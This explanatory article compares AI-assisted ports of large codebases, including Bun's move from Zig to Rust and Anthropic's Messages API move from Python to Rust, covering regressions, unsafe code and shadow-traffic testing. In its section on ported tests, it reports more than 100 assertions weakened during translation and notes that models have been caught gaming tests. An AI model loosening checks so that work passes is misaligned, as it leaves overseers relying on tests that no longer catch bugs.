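Both lines check a number and also add a file to the list that Bun's development server uses for hot reloading, which updates a page in the browser as the programmer edits the code. Zig's `assert` is an ordinary function, so the call to `insertStale` added the file in every build. Rust's `debug_assert!` is a macro that disappears from release builds, so the call to `insert_stale` disappeared too, and hot reloading broke for some projects that used React.

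A reviewer comparing the two versions line by line would see a perfect match, and debug builds gave no hint of trouble. A safe translation does the work first and only then checks the result:

```rust
let index = graph.insert_stale(&source, false)?;
debug_assert!(index == refresh_index);
```

Another mistake was a single number. Bun keeps a global list of long file names. When the main list fills up, further names go into overflow blocks. In Zig, the compiler worked out the size of a block from the size of the list (a quarter of it, or 2,048 names). Passing that value through in Rust needed some extra code, so the model put in a placeholder:

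```rust
pub const BSS_OVERFLOW_BLOCK_SIZE: usize = 64;
```

A comment above the line marked the number as a placeholder until a later phase, but that phase ended without anyone replacing it. The program starts a new block when one is full, so the code works with any positive number, and 64 looks like a harmless choice about efficiency.

The trouble is that the number of blocks is limited. Sumner's figures fit a main list of 8,192 names and room for 4,095 blocks:

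- Original: 8,192 + 4,095 × 2,048 = 8,394,752 names
- Port: 8,192 + 4,095 × 64 = 270,272 names

The Rust port of Bun crashed on projects with more than 270,000 file names. The port had copied an old bug from the Zig code, which would have tried to use one more block than there was room for when the blocks ran out. Nobody had ever reached the limit in Zig because it was 8 million file names, and hardly any project has that many.

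The old macOS and Linux builds also left out bounds checks, the tests that stop a program from writing past the end of a list. Those builds would have overwritten whatever came next in memory, whereas Rust stopped the program. This is safer, but it stopped projects that had worked the week before.

The other regressions Sumner describes are smaller. Bun crashed on certain text with an odd number of bytes, because the new helper function, unlike the old one, did not ignore the last byte. One command printed the package name `oxfmt` as `oxfmtr`, because the new code looked for colour codes after the name was inserted, not before.

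### Thirteen thousand uses of `unsafe`

At any moment, Rust allows a piece of data to have either one reference that can change it or any number that can only read it, and no reference may outlive the data. Some correct programs can't meet these rules, so Rust has the keyword `unsafe`. Inside an `unsafe` block, the programmer may follow a raw pointer (a bare memory address, with no record of whether the data is still there) or call a function written in C. The compiler can't check those operations, so the programmer has to make sure they are safe. *AdaTrans* (2026), a paper on translating C to Rust, states that the guarantee of memory safety depends on the absence of `unsafe` blocks.

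In July, Bun had about 13,000 `unsafe` blocks, covering some 27,000 of its 780,000 lines. It has so many because about a fifth of Bun is C++, and because Bun includes large C and C++ libraries, among them JavaScriptCore, the JavaScript engine from Apple's Safari browser. Every call from Rust to this code needs `unsafe`, whoever writes it. According to Sumner, 78% of the blocks are a single line, containing either one such call or one pointer that came from C++.

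Much of the rest comes from translating the code literally. Zig code passes raw pointers around freely, and several parts of Bun may hold a pointer to the same network connection and change it. Safe Rust does not allow this. The translator can either redesign the data structure, so that the new code no longer matches the old, or keep the raw pointers and wrap each use in `unsafe`. Sumner had chosen to keep the new code close to the old. The guide told the models not to use raw pointers merely to get past the compiler, but the original design often made them hard to avoid.

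Soon after the merge, critics compared how often Bun and Deno, a rival program that also uses Rust, use `unsafe`. In *Bun's Rust rewrite has been merged*, a discussion on the programmers' forum Lobsters, one participant thinks the comparison missed that Deno keeps the code connecting it to its JavaScript engine in a separate repository. Another, who has done paid work for Deno, replies that even that code has remarkably little `unsafe` beyond the calls to the engine, because people worked hard to remove it. So a program like Bun could use `unsafe` less, but that would require the redesign that the port put off.

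Between 3 and 4% of the lines are in `unsafe` blocks, but that share understates the problem, because one bad pointer in such a block can corrupt data that safe code uses elsewhere. Still, the port should be compared with the old Bun, where the compiler checked none of the Zig code for these errors and no keyword marked the risky places. The team can now search for `unsafe` and review the results.

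The team has started on this. *Bun’s Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), a digest of changes from the week of the merge, lists fixes for 36 security issues and a clean-up of problems that Miri, a checker for `unsafe` code, can detect. By July the team had also completed 11 rounds of security review with another Anthropic product. New fuzzers had run Bun's parsers 100 billion times, which led to about 15 proposed fixes.

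### Can tests that missed the old bugs vouch for the new code?

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, replied to Sumner the next day. He isn't neutral either, since Bun was among the best-known programs written in Zig and its makers used to donate $60,000 a year to the foundation behind the language. But his technical objections can still be judged on their merits.

Kelley's main objection in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) concerns the tests. Sumner wanted to leave Zig because Bun had so many bugs, all of which the test suite had missed. Kelley asks how the same suite can be good enough to justify accepting a million lines of unreviewed code.

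A port can preserve behaviour without being free of bugs. It preserves behaviour if it gives the same answers as the old program, even where those answers are wrong. A perfect port of a buggy program therefore has all the old bugs, and its users are no worse off than before. To justify merging the port, Sumner needed evidence only that it preserved behaviour. A test suite can provide good evidence of that, even though the old program had bugs the suite never caught.

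Translation mistakes can survive where the old bugs did, in behavior the tests didn't check. Both of the regressions described above passed more than a million checks. But translation mistakes probably escape the tests less often than memory bugs do. If a model reverses a condition while translating a line, the line gives the wrong answer every time, and almost any test that runs it will fail. A use-after-free can give the right answer a thousand times and then crash because another thread happened to run first. The same test suite can therefore be good at catching translation mistakes and poor at catching memory bugs, which Rust's compiler looks for on every path through safe code, tested or not.

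Sumner did not rely on the test suite alone, and he writes that a change of this size was bound to introduce some regressions. He read a lot of the Rust alongside the Zig, and two model instances reviewed every line, so the code was "unreviewed" only in the sense that no person read all of it. But the reviewers were the same model as the translator and are likely to miss the same things. The `debug_assert!` line got past two reviewers.

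Kelley is right that a passing test suite couldn't show that the new Bun was sound, though it could show that it was close to the old one. The 19 regressions known after eight weeks of testing by early users suggest that it was close. Users would need to run it for much longer to find mistakes as well hidden as the limit on file names.

### Which gains needed a new language?

Kelley also argues that several of the advertised improvements had nothing to do with Rust. Here the evidence is mostly on his side. The table combines Sumner's July figures with those in the August release post from Bun:

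| Improvement | Old | New | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory after 2,000 builds in one process | 6,745 MB | 609 MB | Leak fixes, which `Drop` made easier |
| Speed of web servers and build tools | | 2–5% faster | Optimizing Rust and C++ code together |
| Size of the Linux program | 88.5 MB | 77.0 MB | Less generated code, linker settings, smaller language data |
| Peak memory of web servers under load | | 13–48% lower | Mostly not stated; the post describes a new memory allocator |
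| Processor use of an idle server | | 5 times lower | Allocator and garbage-collector changes |

The speed gain comes from link-time optimization, in which the compiler improves the whole program after joining its parts. Kelley points out that Zig has supported this for as long as Bun has existed. It was on by default until his team had to turn it off because of errors in LLVM, the compiler toolkit that Zig and Rust share.

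The program first shrank by 4 to 7 MB, depending on the platform. Sumner says this was largely because the Zig code had overused `comptime`, a feature that generates code during compilation, and Kelley says his team had been warning Bun's developers about that for years. The later savings came from work that could have been done in either language. Some of the savings were gone by August, when the Linux version had grown from 70 MB in the July preview to 77 MB in the finished release. The macOS version ended up about 1 MB larger than the old one.

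The memory leak in Bun's bundler is the strongest argument for Rust. Each time a program called the bundler, it leaked about 3 MB. The team attempted a fix in Zig but never merged it, because Zig has no equivalent of Rust's `Drop` and nobody could be confident that the fix freed everything exactly once.

Kelley argues more broadly that teams get rid of bugs by spending time on them. His example is TigerBeetle, a database written in Zig. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) describes one of Zig's tools for this work, a memory allocator for tests that reports leaks and double frees. It catches errors only in memory allocated through it, which leaves out JavaScriptCore and the other C++ code. It also catches them only on code paths that some test runs, and Bun's worst bugs were on untested paths.

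Still, nobody compared the rewrite with spending the same effort on the Zig code. Sumner could have had 64 instances look for memory bugs in it for eleven days, with the same reviewers and the same $165,000. That might have removed many of the 128 old bugs he counted as fixed in July, without the risk of translation mistakes. It would not have stopped careless new code from introducing leaks, which is why he wanted a compiler to enforce the rules.

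Sumner also says the team was fuzzing Bun around the clock before the port, but Kelley says the team told him it was not fuzzing anything. Kelley also wanted to know how long the new Bun takes to compile. He can build the Zig compiler, which is about the same size as the old Bun, in 16 seconds and rebuild it after an edit in 90 milliseconds. Rust is known for slow compilation, and Sumner's account includes no build times, so the extra checks may mean that developers wait longer for a build after every edit.

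### Fourteen weeks from merge to release

The merge put the port into Bun's main code and its preview builds, but most users install stable releases. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, found at the end of July that Bun had gone 11 weeks without a release, the longest gap since 2022. Between 9 and 27 July, open pull requests from Bun's automated account rose from 1,277 to 2,475. Lockwood suggests that if the work was still costing $10,000 a day, the total was approaching $800,000. The daily rate is a guess, but he is right that the well-known price covers only the work up to the merge.

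Users were getting impatient too. Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* lists announced dates that had slipped, beginning with 7 July. By mid-August there were more than 5,000 open pull requests, and the automated account had made 15,800 commits in a month, compared with Sumner's 790. Piirainen also took the number of `unsafe` blocks as a sign that the port had not delivered the memory safety it was meant to provide.

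Version 1.4 came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. *Bun 1.4* (Sumner, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced many new features along with the change of language, and it gave the port so little space that Willison (2026) thought the release notes had played it down. Without those features, the team could have released the port sooner, but it would still have needed time to find the regressions.

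The release post reports more than 2,900 fixed issues. That number can't be compared with the 19 regressions, because it goes back to version 1.3.0 and includes months of work on the Zig code. The post also describes a check that suits a port especially well. A Claude session continuously feeds inputs to the preview builds, the last Zig version and Node.js, and compares the outputs. This is McKeeman's differential testing with two reference programs. When the two versions of Bun produce different outputs, Node.js helps show which one is wrong.

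### The port in use

Anthropic moved Claude Code to the new Bun on 17 June, two months before the stable release. Sumner reports that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison verified the move on his own computer by finding the then unreleased version number 1.4.0 and the names of 563 Rust source files inside the Claude Code program. He concluded that the port was running on millions of devices. This is a severe test of the parts of Bun that Claude Code uses, but all those devices run the same application, so the other parts are not tested.

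Prisma, an outside company with different needs, also had good results (Prisma, 2026). It hosts customers' applications on Bun, pausing idle ones and resuming them when visitors return. On the old version, a resumed application could hang forever because Bun still treated its dead database connections as live. This stopped happening on the new version. Prisma also cites a test that repeatedly read the same stored file. The old version passed 900 MB of memory after about 96 rounds and eventually ran out, while the new one stayed below about 118 MB for 4,096 rounds.

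A port that only preserved behaviour would have kept both faults. Either Rust's automatic clean-up released resources that the Zig code did not, or someone had fixed the faults in the meantime. Prisma compared finished builds, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations. Prisma claims only that the failures it kept running into were gone, and says that the `unsafe` code still needs auditing.

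Updates since August have fixed hundreds more issues and introduced some new ones. On 4 September, *Bun v1.4.1* (Sumner, 2026) listed 202 fixed issues. One day later, *Bun v1.4.2* (Dylan, 2026) corrected two regressions that came from v1.4.1 rather than from the port. One was a memory leak in which a timer kept a reference to data the program no longer needed. Rust doesn't prevent this kind of leak, because data that is still referenced counts as in use.

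The libraries that Bun includes also kept their own flaws. In October, The Hacker News' *Brotli Decoder Flaw Behind Node.js RCE Also Affects Bun, Python and Other* (2026) reported a flaw in a decoder for Brotli, a compression format. Researchers had used the flaw to run their own code on one build of Node.js. Bun used the same decoder, and translating Bun's own code had not changed it. Bun version 1.4.4 included the fix. Allam's *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier* (2026) announced that the hosting company Trigger.dev was offering that version for its customers' background jobs by 30 October.

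エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), a Japanese developer's log from November, records four things that broke in an upgrade from Bun 1.3.14 to 1.4.4. For example, Bun no longer had the function `writeHeader`, which is replaced by `writeHead`, and it rejected a loosely written settings file that it used to accept. All four had simple fixes in the user's own code. The log refers readers to the official list of breaking changes. Because 1.4 includes both these intended changes and the port, anyone who runs into a new failure after upgrading has to work out which of them caused it.

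## What happens when a port must match a live service, not only its tests?

A programmer who has trouble with Bun 1.4 can go back to version 1.3.14 and wait, but the customers of a web service can't, because the company that runs it decides when new code goes live. From then on, every customer's software depends on the new code, and some of that software will rely on quirks of the old code that no test covers.

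When Anthropic moved its Messages API from Python to Rust, the new version had to match a live service as well as pass tests. The API is the interface through which customers' software and Anthropic's own applications, including Claude Code, send text to Claude and receive replies. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) likens ports of large, well-tested programs to Sudoku, where finding a solution is hard but checking it is easy. A port of a live service can instead be easy to write but hard to check.

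TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust, Cutting CPU Use* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a first version of the core of Anthropic's API in about a week. By April the Rust code passed about 98% of its tests, but getting it ready for customers took months, and Anthropic did not move public traffic to it until September.

### Why not rewrite only the slow part?

日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、Claude APIをRustへ全面移行 CPU7割減、初版はClaudeが書く* (2026), a Japanese news article, closely follows Anthropic's account. The company built the API in Python in 2023 because its research code used Python. At first the API mostly passed requests to the model and returned its replies. By late 2025 it had to check each request, convert it into the form the model reads, split it into tokens and screen it with safety classifiers. It also had to separate the text of each reply from the model's reasoning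 and tool calls. Python added overhead at every step, and traffic grew about 1,800-fold between early 2024 and autumn 2026.

In 2024 an engineer had proposed moving to Go or Rust, and a colleague had flatly ruled it out. Anthropic first tried the standard remedy of rewriting only the slowest part. It used Rust for the code that interprets the model's output, and called that code from Python. This cut the API's processor use by 8 to 10%, but every token in a reply now crossed between the two languages three times. Anthropic decided the saving wasn't worth the extra complexity.

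A short formula shows why partial rewrites often disappoint. Let f be the share of processor time that the old part uses, s the speed-up from rewriting it, and c the cost of the crossings as a share of the old total. Then

saving = f(1 − 1/s) − c

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the part takes 20% of the running time, Rust makes it ten times faster, and the crossings add 9%. The rewrite saves 18%, but the crossings cancel half of that. Even if the crossings took no time and the Rust code ran instantly, the saving could not exceed 20%.

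The complete port removed the crossings and cut processor use per request by about 70%, so the same machine can handle more than three times as many requests. For requests from Claude Code customers, the median wait for the first piece of a reply fell by about 20%. This gain was smaller, presumably because much of the wait is for the model, which the port didn't change.

### How 98% and a quarter can both be right

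The API had about 700 integration tests, so a 98% pass rate leaves about 14 failures. In the same month, Anthropic compared the input that each version prepared for the model from real requests. The inputs matched for only about a quarter of the requests.

The test-suite percentage counts each test once, however common or rare the situation it covers, while the live percentage counts a fault every time a customer triggers it. The live comparison was also stricter, because a difference of a few bytes anywhere in the input was a mismatch, whereas a test usually checks only a few chosen features of a result.

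Small faults also add up quickly. Suppose that the new version has 20 of them, that each one alters 7% of requests, and that they strike independently. (These numbers are invented.) A request matches only if it escapes all 20:

0.93^20 ≈ 0.23

If a port has 20 independent faults and each leaves 93% of requests unaffected, about 23% of requests will match the live service. The tests can still all pass if none of them triggers a fault.

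The same invented example shows how the match rate would move as the team fixed the faults:

| Faults left | Requests that match |
|---|---|
| 20 | 23% |
| 15 | 34% |
| 10 | 48% |
| 5 | 70% |
| 1 | 93% |
| 0 | 100% |

The first five fixes raise the match rate by 11 percentage points and the last five raise it by 30. A team that watched only this rate would think its early progress was slow. The rate is also a poor guide to how many faults remain, since a single fault that affected three-quarters of requests would produce nearly the same rate as these 20 faults combined.

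One of the real faults involved emoji and certain other characters. Python wrote them as numeric codes, while Rust wrote the characters themselves. With the usual settings of the two languages' libraries for JSON, a common text format for data, a smiling face comes out like this:

```
Python:  "\ud83d\ude00"
Rust:    "😀"
```

An ordinary program that decodes JSON gets the same character from both lines, but a language model that receives the undecoded text gets two different inputs. Because the model accepts almost any text, the mistake produces no error message, though it may change the reply slightly.

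A bigger test suite could have covered more combinations of known settings, but combining settings can't produce an input that nobody thought of, such as one with an emoji. Customers send such inputs all day. Anthropic points out that 20 features that can each be on or off have more than a million combinations, and that testing them all at one per second would take 12 days for a single model. Testing combinations is a little easier than this suggests, because many machines can share the work and about a dozen well-chosen tests can cover every pair of settings.

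### Tests that grew weaker in translation

Even the 98% was somewhat suspect, because Anthropic had to port the tests too. Unlike Bun's tests, they depended on the old code. When Anthropic inspected the ported tests, it found more than 100 places where they checked less than the originals.

The line in a test that states what must be true is called an assertion. This invented pair shows how one can lose its force:

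```python
# Original test
assert reply["error"]["message"] == "max_tokens must be at least 1"
```

```rust
// Ported test
assert!(reply["error"]["message"].is_string());
```

The first line requires one particular message, while the second accepts any text, including a message about a different error. Each counts as one passing test, so the pass rate does not show the change. If each loosened assertion was in a different test, the changes affected about one test in seven.

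A model that has to make a failing test pass can change either the program or the test, and researchers have caught models gaming tests in other settings. Some of the looser checks may have a more innocent cause, such as a comparison that was awkward to write in Rust. Either way, a looser check can miss bugs that the original would have caught, so a team that ports its tests needs to review them separately from the program, with the old assertions alongside. It can also put a deliberate mistake into the new program and see whether the ported test fails.

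### One reply for two versions

Since the tests could not show whether the versions matched, Anthropic used the running Python service as the reference for correct behavior. It used shadow traffic, in which the new service gets copies of real requests and a program compares its answers with the old service's, but never returns the new answers to users. Sending each request through both services from start to finish would not work, because Claude can give different replies to the same input. Running the model twice would also risk counting a request twice towards a customer's bill and usage limits.

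Anthropic ran the model once and used its reply for both versions:

1. The Python version turns a customer's request into input for the model, and the model replies.
2. The Rust version gets a copy of the request and prepares its own input, and a program compares the two inputs.
3. The Rust version gets a copy of the reply that the model has already given and processes it, and a program compares the results.
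4. The customer receives only the answer from the Python version.

This splits the comparison in two. Both versions process the same reply even if the Rust version prepares the wrong input, so a difference in step 3 must come from the code that handles replies.

Shadow traffic, which is a copy of live traffic sent to the new service, can reveal faults that tests miss. Vinext's tests missed its mixed-up sessions because they sent one request at a time. A service receiving shadow traffic handles many requests at once, and if it mixed up two customers' data, its answers would probably stop matching those of the old service. The code also runs as it will in production, so the comparison would catch a mistake like Bun's lost `debug_assert!` step.

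Comparing responses to copied requests can still miss rare faults. If a fault affects a fraction p of requests, the chance that it never appears among n copied requests is (1 − p)^n. With a million copies, a fault that affects one request in 100,000 is practically certain to appear. A fault that affects one in ten million has about a 90% chance of staying hidden, although a service that handles a billion requests will run into it about 100 times. The formula holds only if future requests resemble the copied ones, and they may not if, for example, a customer starts using an old, neglected option the week after the switch.

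A copied request also has no user waiting for it to finish, so a simple comparison won't show what happens when a user disconnects partway through a reply.

Copying requests is riskier when a request does something in the outside world. For example, carelessly copying requests to a new email service would send every message twice. Resend, a company that sends email for other companies' software, moved its email API from Node.js to Go in 2026. *Migrating our Email API to Go* (Pacheco, Kubo and Kinoshita, 2026) describes checks that would suit any port, whether a person or a model writes the new code. Resend's test system sent the same requests to both versions and compared the responses, database rows, stored files and effects on rate limits.

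It also covered what happens when a customer's program gets no answer and sends its request again. The service has to recognize the repeat and not send a second email. A response can look correct while the database row behind it is wrong, and the customer may not find out until days later.

Resend then split live traffic evenly between the two versions, and by October it had moved everything to Go. During the split, the Go version's median response time was about half that of the old version, and it used 180 MB of memory compared with 1.3 GB. Because both versions were handling customers' requests at the same time, this is a fairer comparison than the month before a switch against the month after.

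### Finding faults without reading customers' text

日本時事新聞 reports that Anthropic read neither customers' requests, which contain private text, nor Claude's replies for this work. To help explain mismatches without them, the comparison kept a fingerprint of each difference, which recorded the processing stage where it arose, where in the text it began and how long it was.

This is often enough to recognize a fault. The smiling face takes 12 bytes in Python's notation and four in Rust's, so every request with one such emoji leaves a difference of eight bytes. If the Rust input is shorter by the same amount in thousands of records, always where the tool descriptions begin, a single missing description would explain them all. The grouping can't be perfect, since two faults may leave the same fingerprint and one fault may leave several, but a list of fingerprints is much easier to work through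 than the mismatched requests themselves.

A program grouped the differences every 10 to 30 minutes. When a new kind appeared, it alerted a coordinating instance of Claude, which assigned another instance to investigate and opened a thread in the company's Slack so that engineers could follow the work. The second instance had only the fingerprint, so it had to guess what sort of request could cause such a difference, write one and check whether the two versions produced different results. If they did, it changed the Rust code until the results matched. Each check took less than a second because it didn't involve the model.

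The agent could not approve its own fixes, so an engineer reviewed each one. The team then added the fix to the comparison with live traffic and checked whether the fingerprint had disappeared. The live check matters because an agent can reproduce a symptom with a different cause from the one affecting customers. The request it invented would then match after the fix, but customers' requests would still leave the same fingerprint.

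### A fix that matched and was still wrong

By mid-May, one of the biggest remaining differences concerned web search. Claude can search the web if its input includes a description of the search tool, but the Rust version was leaving this description out. The agent working on this proposed copying the description into a file that the Rust version would read, and with that change the inputs matched.

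The engineer rejected the shortcut. Another service inside Anthropic supplied the description, and the Rust version would have to call that service before release anyway, so the shortcut's code would have been thrown away. The copy would also have been out of date as soon as somebody edited the original description.

No amount of shadow traffic could have exposed this problem in May, because the outputs were identical then. Comparing outputs can test how a program handles current requests and data, but not whether the way it gets its answers will keep working.

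The team recorded the reasons for such rejections and the right fix where later instances of Claude could read them. In June, Claude condensed about 60 review comments into draft rules, which engineers edited and adopted. One rule was to copy Python's behaviour exactly and never guess at it. Claude then searched the existing Rust code for violations and found seven more places that relied on a guess. Sumner had similarly changed the instructions that led to bad code during the Bun port, but here the lessons came from people's reviews of individual repairs.

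The company kept adding features to the Python version during the port, so another automatic check required anyone who changed the Python code to deal with the Rust side as well. Otherwise, the two versions could have diverged again without the agents noticing.

Anthropic made the switch in September without taking the service down. The company wrote the account of the port itself, and the account centers on a product it sells. But Anthropic included some unflattering figures, such as the match rate of about a quarter and the 100 weakened tests, which are also the most useful figures for anyone planning a similar port.

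### GitHub's Copilot runtime, one component at a time

Anthropic built a complete second version beside the first, while GitHub replaced the Copilot runtime in place. The runtime manages an agent's sessions, tools and calls to the model. GitHub's command-line assistant and the Copilot features in Microsoft's programming tools both use it.

The old runtime was written in TypeScript and ran on Node.js. InfoQ reports that the team connected the old and new code through N-API, an interface that lets Node.js load compiled code. This let TypeScript code call Rust functions much as it would call its own. The team could therefore replace one component at a time, leave the rest in TypeScript, and still have a complete runtime to test and release. Automated tests and human review covered the changes, and customers received the new code gradually through ordinary releases.

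The port produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust. InfoQ gives that figure as the size of the original TypeScript code, but Toub, the engineer who led the port, gives 800,000 lines as the size of the new Rust version. The 128 pull requests averaged about 6,250 lines each, at a rate of nearly nine a week for 14.5 weeks.

GitHub's publicity credited the work to "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls this true in a narrow sense. Toub led the port, but teammates reviewed the work and built the bindings, the code through which programs in other languages use the runtime. Toub, quoted by Downie, described the work more carefully as done "primarily by a single developer".

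The tokens cost roughly $120,000, or about 15 cents per line of Rust. Bun's port cost about 21 cents per line of Rust at list prices. The two figures are close enough to suggest a typical cost, but lines of code are a crude unit. Neither figure includes salaries, and the $120,000 does not count the contributions of the reviewers and the other developers.

Jovanović also notes that no human read all of the Rust. At 400 lines an hour, which is fast for careful review, 800,000 lines would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. The reviewers had 14.5 weeks and other jobs to do. GitHub therefore had to rely on automatic checks for much of its code, as Bun did, but unlike Bun it could watch how each component behaved in use before replacing the next.

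An application can run the new runtime as a separate process and exchange messages with it, or load it into its own process and call it directly. In GitHub's benchmarks, the Rust runtime was 3 to 6 times faster than the old one as a separate process and 6 to 21 times faster inside the application. Loading it into the application is also a bigger change, because a crash in the runtime can then bring down the whole program. In early October, GitHub still offered this option only to users who asked for it. The benchmarks measure the runtime, not the model, so someone who waits ten seconds for a model's reply will still wait about ten seconds.

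### Copilot Cowork, a port of a young program

Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft product, carries out multi-step office tasks for users. A small team started it in an empty repository in January 2026 and released it worldwide about four and a half months later. The team then moved its runtime from Python to Rust while customers were using it. Brekelmans (2026), one of the engineers, says in *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* that agents wrote most of the code.

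This program was much younger than the Messages API, which had been in service for about three years. Spolsky's warning about lost knowledge hardly applies, since the Python code was less than a year old and its team was still there. The code also had less time to build up quirks that customers rely on. A successful port of such a young program is weaker evidence about old software than the port's size or speed might suggest.

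The team divided the checking by risk. Automatic checks and reviewing agents examined every change. Engineers wrote the specifications, set the limits on architecture and security, and focused their own review on risky changes, effects in production, and cases where the checks or reviewers disagreed. Agents could propose changes but could not decide what was allowed.

On 21 October, nine engineers merged 1,211 pull requests into Cowork's main code. That is about 135 each, or one every three and a half minutes for each engineer over an eight-hour day. The figure covers everything merged that day, so it doesn't measure the speed of the port. But at that rate nobody could have read every change closely, so the team's results depended on the checks.

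It is sensible to send disagreements between reviewers to a person, but this doesn't catch mistakes that all the reviewers make. Brekelmans lists testing the checks themselves among the six practices the team adopted. Anthropic's weakened assertions show why the checks need testing. At more than a thousand changes a day, a check that has stopped working can let through a lot of bad code before anyone notices.

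### What does gradual replacement cost, and what does it buy?

Anthropic compares its port to the ship of Theseus, whose owners replaced it plank by plank. GitHub did more or less that. Anthropic built a second ship alongside while the first kept sailing and its crew kept changing the planks. Sumner's all-at-once port of Bun gives a third way to do it:

| | One component at a time | Complete copy beside the old service | All at once |
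|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Copilot runtime | Messages API | Bun |
| Extra code for the port | Connections between the languages | A system to copy and compare traffic | Very little |
| First contact with real use | With the first component | Through shadow traffic | After the merge |
| Features added meanwhile | Go into whichever version of a part is current | Go into both versions | Wait, or need porting later |

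The first benefit of working in pieces is that a failure has fewer possible causes. If something breaks when a new component goes in, the fault is probably in that component or at its edges, so a developer has several thousand lines to search instead of 800,000. If the fault is discovered months later, a developer can search the history by testing the version in the middle and ruling out half of the remaining steps each time. With 128 working steps, seven tests are enough to find the step that introduced the fault. Bun's port had 6,778 commits before the merge, but the program didn't run for much of that history, so that part couldn't be searched this way.

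The team can also keep releasing. GitHub made 135 releases during its port, which took about as long as Bun's users waited for a stable release after the merge. GitHub could also have stopped at any point and still had a working product, which makes it easier to begin a project that may fail. Sumner needed most of his eleven days to find out whether his port would work at all, a tolerable risk for such a short project.

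The drawback is the connecting code, which takes time to write and test and slows the program down, as Anthropic found with its three crossings per token. While it exists, developers have to work in two languages, and a fault may lie in the old part, the new part or the connection between them. Agents somewhat weaken Sumner's objection that such code tends to stay. Temporary code has less time to become permanent in a port that lasts 14.5 weeks than in one that lasts two years, and agents can also remove it afterwards.

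Working in pieces also ties the new program to the old one's structure for as long as the port lasts, because each Rust component has to connect to the rest of the system in the same way as the TypeScript component it replaces. This makes sense when the aim is to preserve behaviour, but it gets in the way when the old structure is the problem. Anthropic's first attempt ran into this on a small scale, because the new parser had to work inside the Python service and most of the overhead the company wanted to remove was outside the parser.

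A parallel copy avoids joins between old and new code and lets the team choose any structure, but the company has to run and maintain two complete services for months. It must also be able to observe the old service without disturbing customers, and to compare responses when a request can have more than one valid response. The Messages API suited this method because its Rust code could prepare the model's input and process a stored reply without doing anything a customer would notice. An email service or a payment system needs more safeguards before it can receive duplicate requests.

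## Which conditions let a model port a large program?

Cloudflare, Anthropic and GitHub worked in different ways, so their methods alone don't explain why they succeeded. Faulkner gives four reasons why Cloudflare's vinext succeeded: Next.js had good documentation, it had a thorough test suite, Vite already provided much of the difficult functionality, and models had recently become good enough. He first writes that all four had to hold at once, but then makes the weaker and more believable claim that without any one of them the approach "doesn't work nearly as well".

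Anthropic's guide, *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code*, gives several reasons why a model can port a large program. A port splits into many units that agents can work on at the same time. The model can see from the old code what to write, and a test suite checks the result. Each failed compilation or test becomes the next item in the work queue. When a mistake recurs, a new written rule can correct it everywhere.

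The guide counts ten ports by Anthropic's developers in a month but describes only two, and companies rarely publish their failures. A list drawn from successes can't show that a condition was necessary. However, one success without a condition is enough to show that it wasn't. On that basis, the two lists merge as follows:

| Condition | What it contributes | Necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of the right behaviour, such as a standard, documentation or the old program | The model knows what to write | Yes |
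| A check that compares the new code with that definition | Mistakes become error messages | Yes |
| A model that can keep a large codebase consistent | Attempts are right often enough to be worth checking | Yes |
| An inherited test suite | Nobody has to build the check | No |
| Work that splits into small units | Agents work in parallel, and a failure points to a small piece of code | No, but large ports can stall without it |
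| Existing components to build on | The model has less to write | No |
| Knowledge of the program from training | The model makes fewer wrong guesses | No |
| Written rules for the whole port | One correction fixes a mistake everywhere | No |
| A person who knows the program | Someone notices what the checks miss | It depends on how good the checks are |

The first two conditions are necessary almost by definition, because a port has to match something and checking the match requires a comparison. Neither list includes a person to correct the model, although Faulkner had to do so regularly.

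### LibJS, where any web page could be a test

Andreas Kling, the founder of the Ladybird web browser, had an unusually strict check when he ported part of LibJS, the browser's JavaScript engine, from C++ to Rust (Kling 2026, *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*). This part reads a script, arranges it into a tree and translates the tree into bytecode, a list of simple instructions that the rest of the engine runs. The port came to about 25,000 lines of Rust and took two weeks with Claude Code and OpenAI's agent Codex. Kling thinks it would have taken him several months by hand.

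Kling required the Rust version to produce the same trees and bytecode as the C++ version, byte for byte. An ordinary test runs a script and checks the result, so it misses a wrong instruction in a branch the script never takes. Comparing the bytecode checks every instruction, including those that never run. Any script can also serve as a test, because the C++ version supplies the expected output. He browsed the web with both versions running in lockstep and compared their output for every script the pages loaded.

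The port caused no regressions in 52,898 tests from test262, the conformance suite for JavaScript, or in 12,461 of Ladybird's own tests. Ladybird (2026) announced in its February update that the Rust version was on by default. Users could still switch back to the C++ version or run the two together.

Because the Rust code had to produce identical output, it imitates details of the C++ code, such as how it assigns storage for temporary values. Kling admits that a Rust programmer wouldn't write it this way. The method works only for a component that always gives the same output for the same input. Kling chose this part of the engine because it was fairly self-contained and well tested. Ladybird had rejected Rust in 2024 because the language is a poor fit for the web's deep hierarchies of objects, so other parts of the browser may be much harder to port.

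Kling also decided what to port and in what order, and steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts. Afterwards he had different models look for mistakes, whereas Bun used the same model to translate and to review.

### Krieger's port, which had no suite to inherit

Mike Krieger, who co-leads Anthropic Labs, ported an internal tool from Python to 165,000 lines of TypeScript. His team ships the tool as a single file. Before the port, building that file took about eight minutes per platform, or 30 minutes for a whole release. Afterward, each build took about two seconds.

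He had no test suite that could run on both versions. Claude wrote a small script that ran the old and new programs through seven realistic scenarios and compared the results. A separate agent worked on each failing scenario, and the loop continued until all seven passed. Claude then designed a larger set of end-to-end tests and ran it four nights in a row, fixing what failed. According to Anthropic's guide, this caught small faults that no list of scenarios would have covered. A final check compared the output of every command with that of the Python original.

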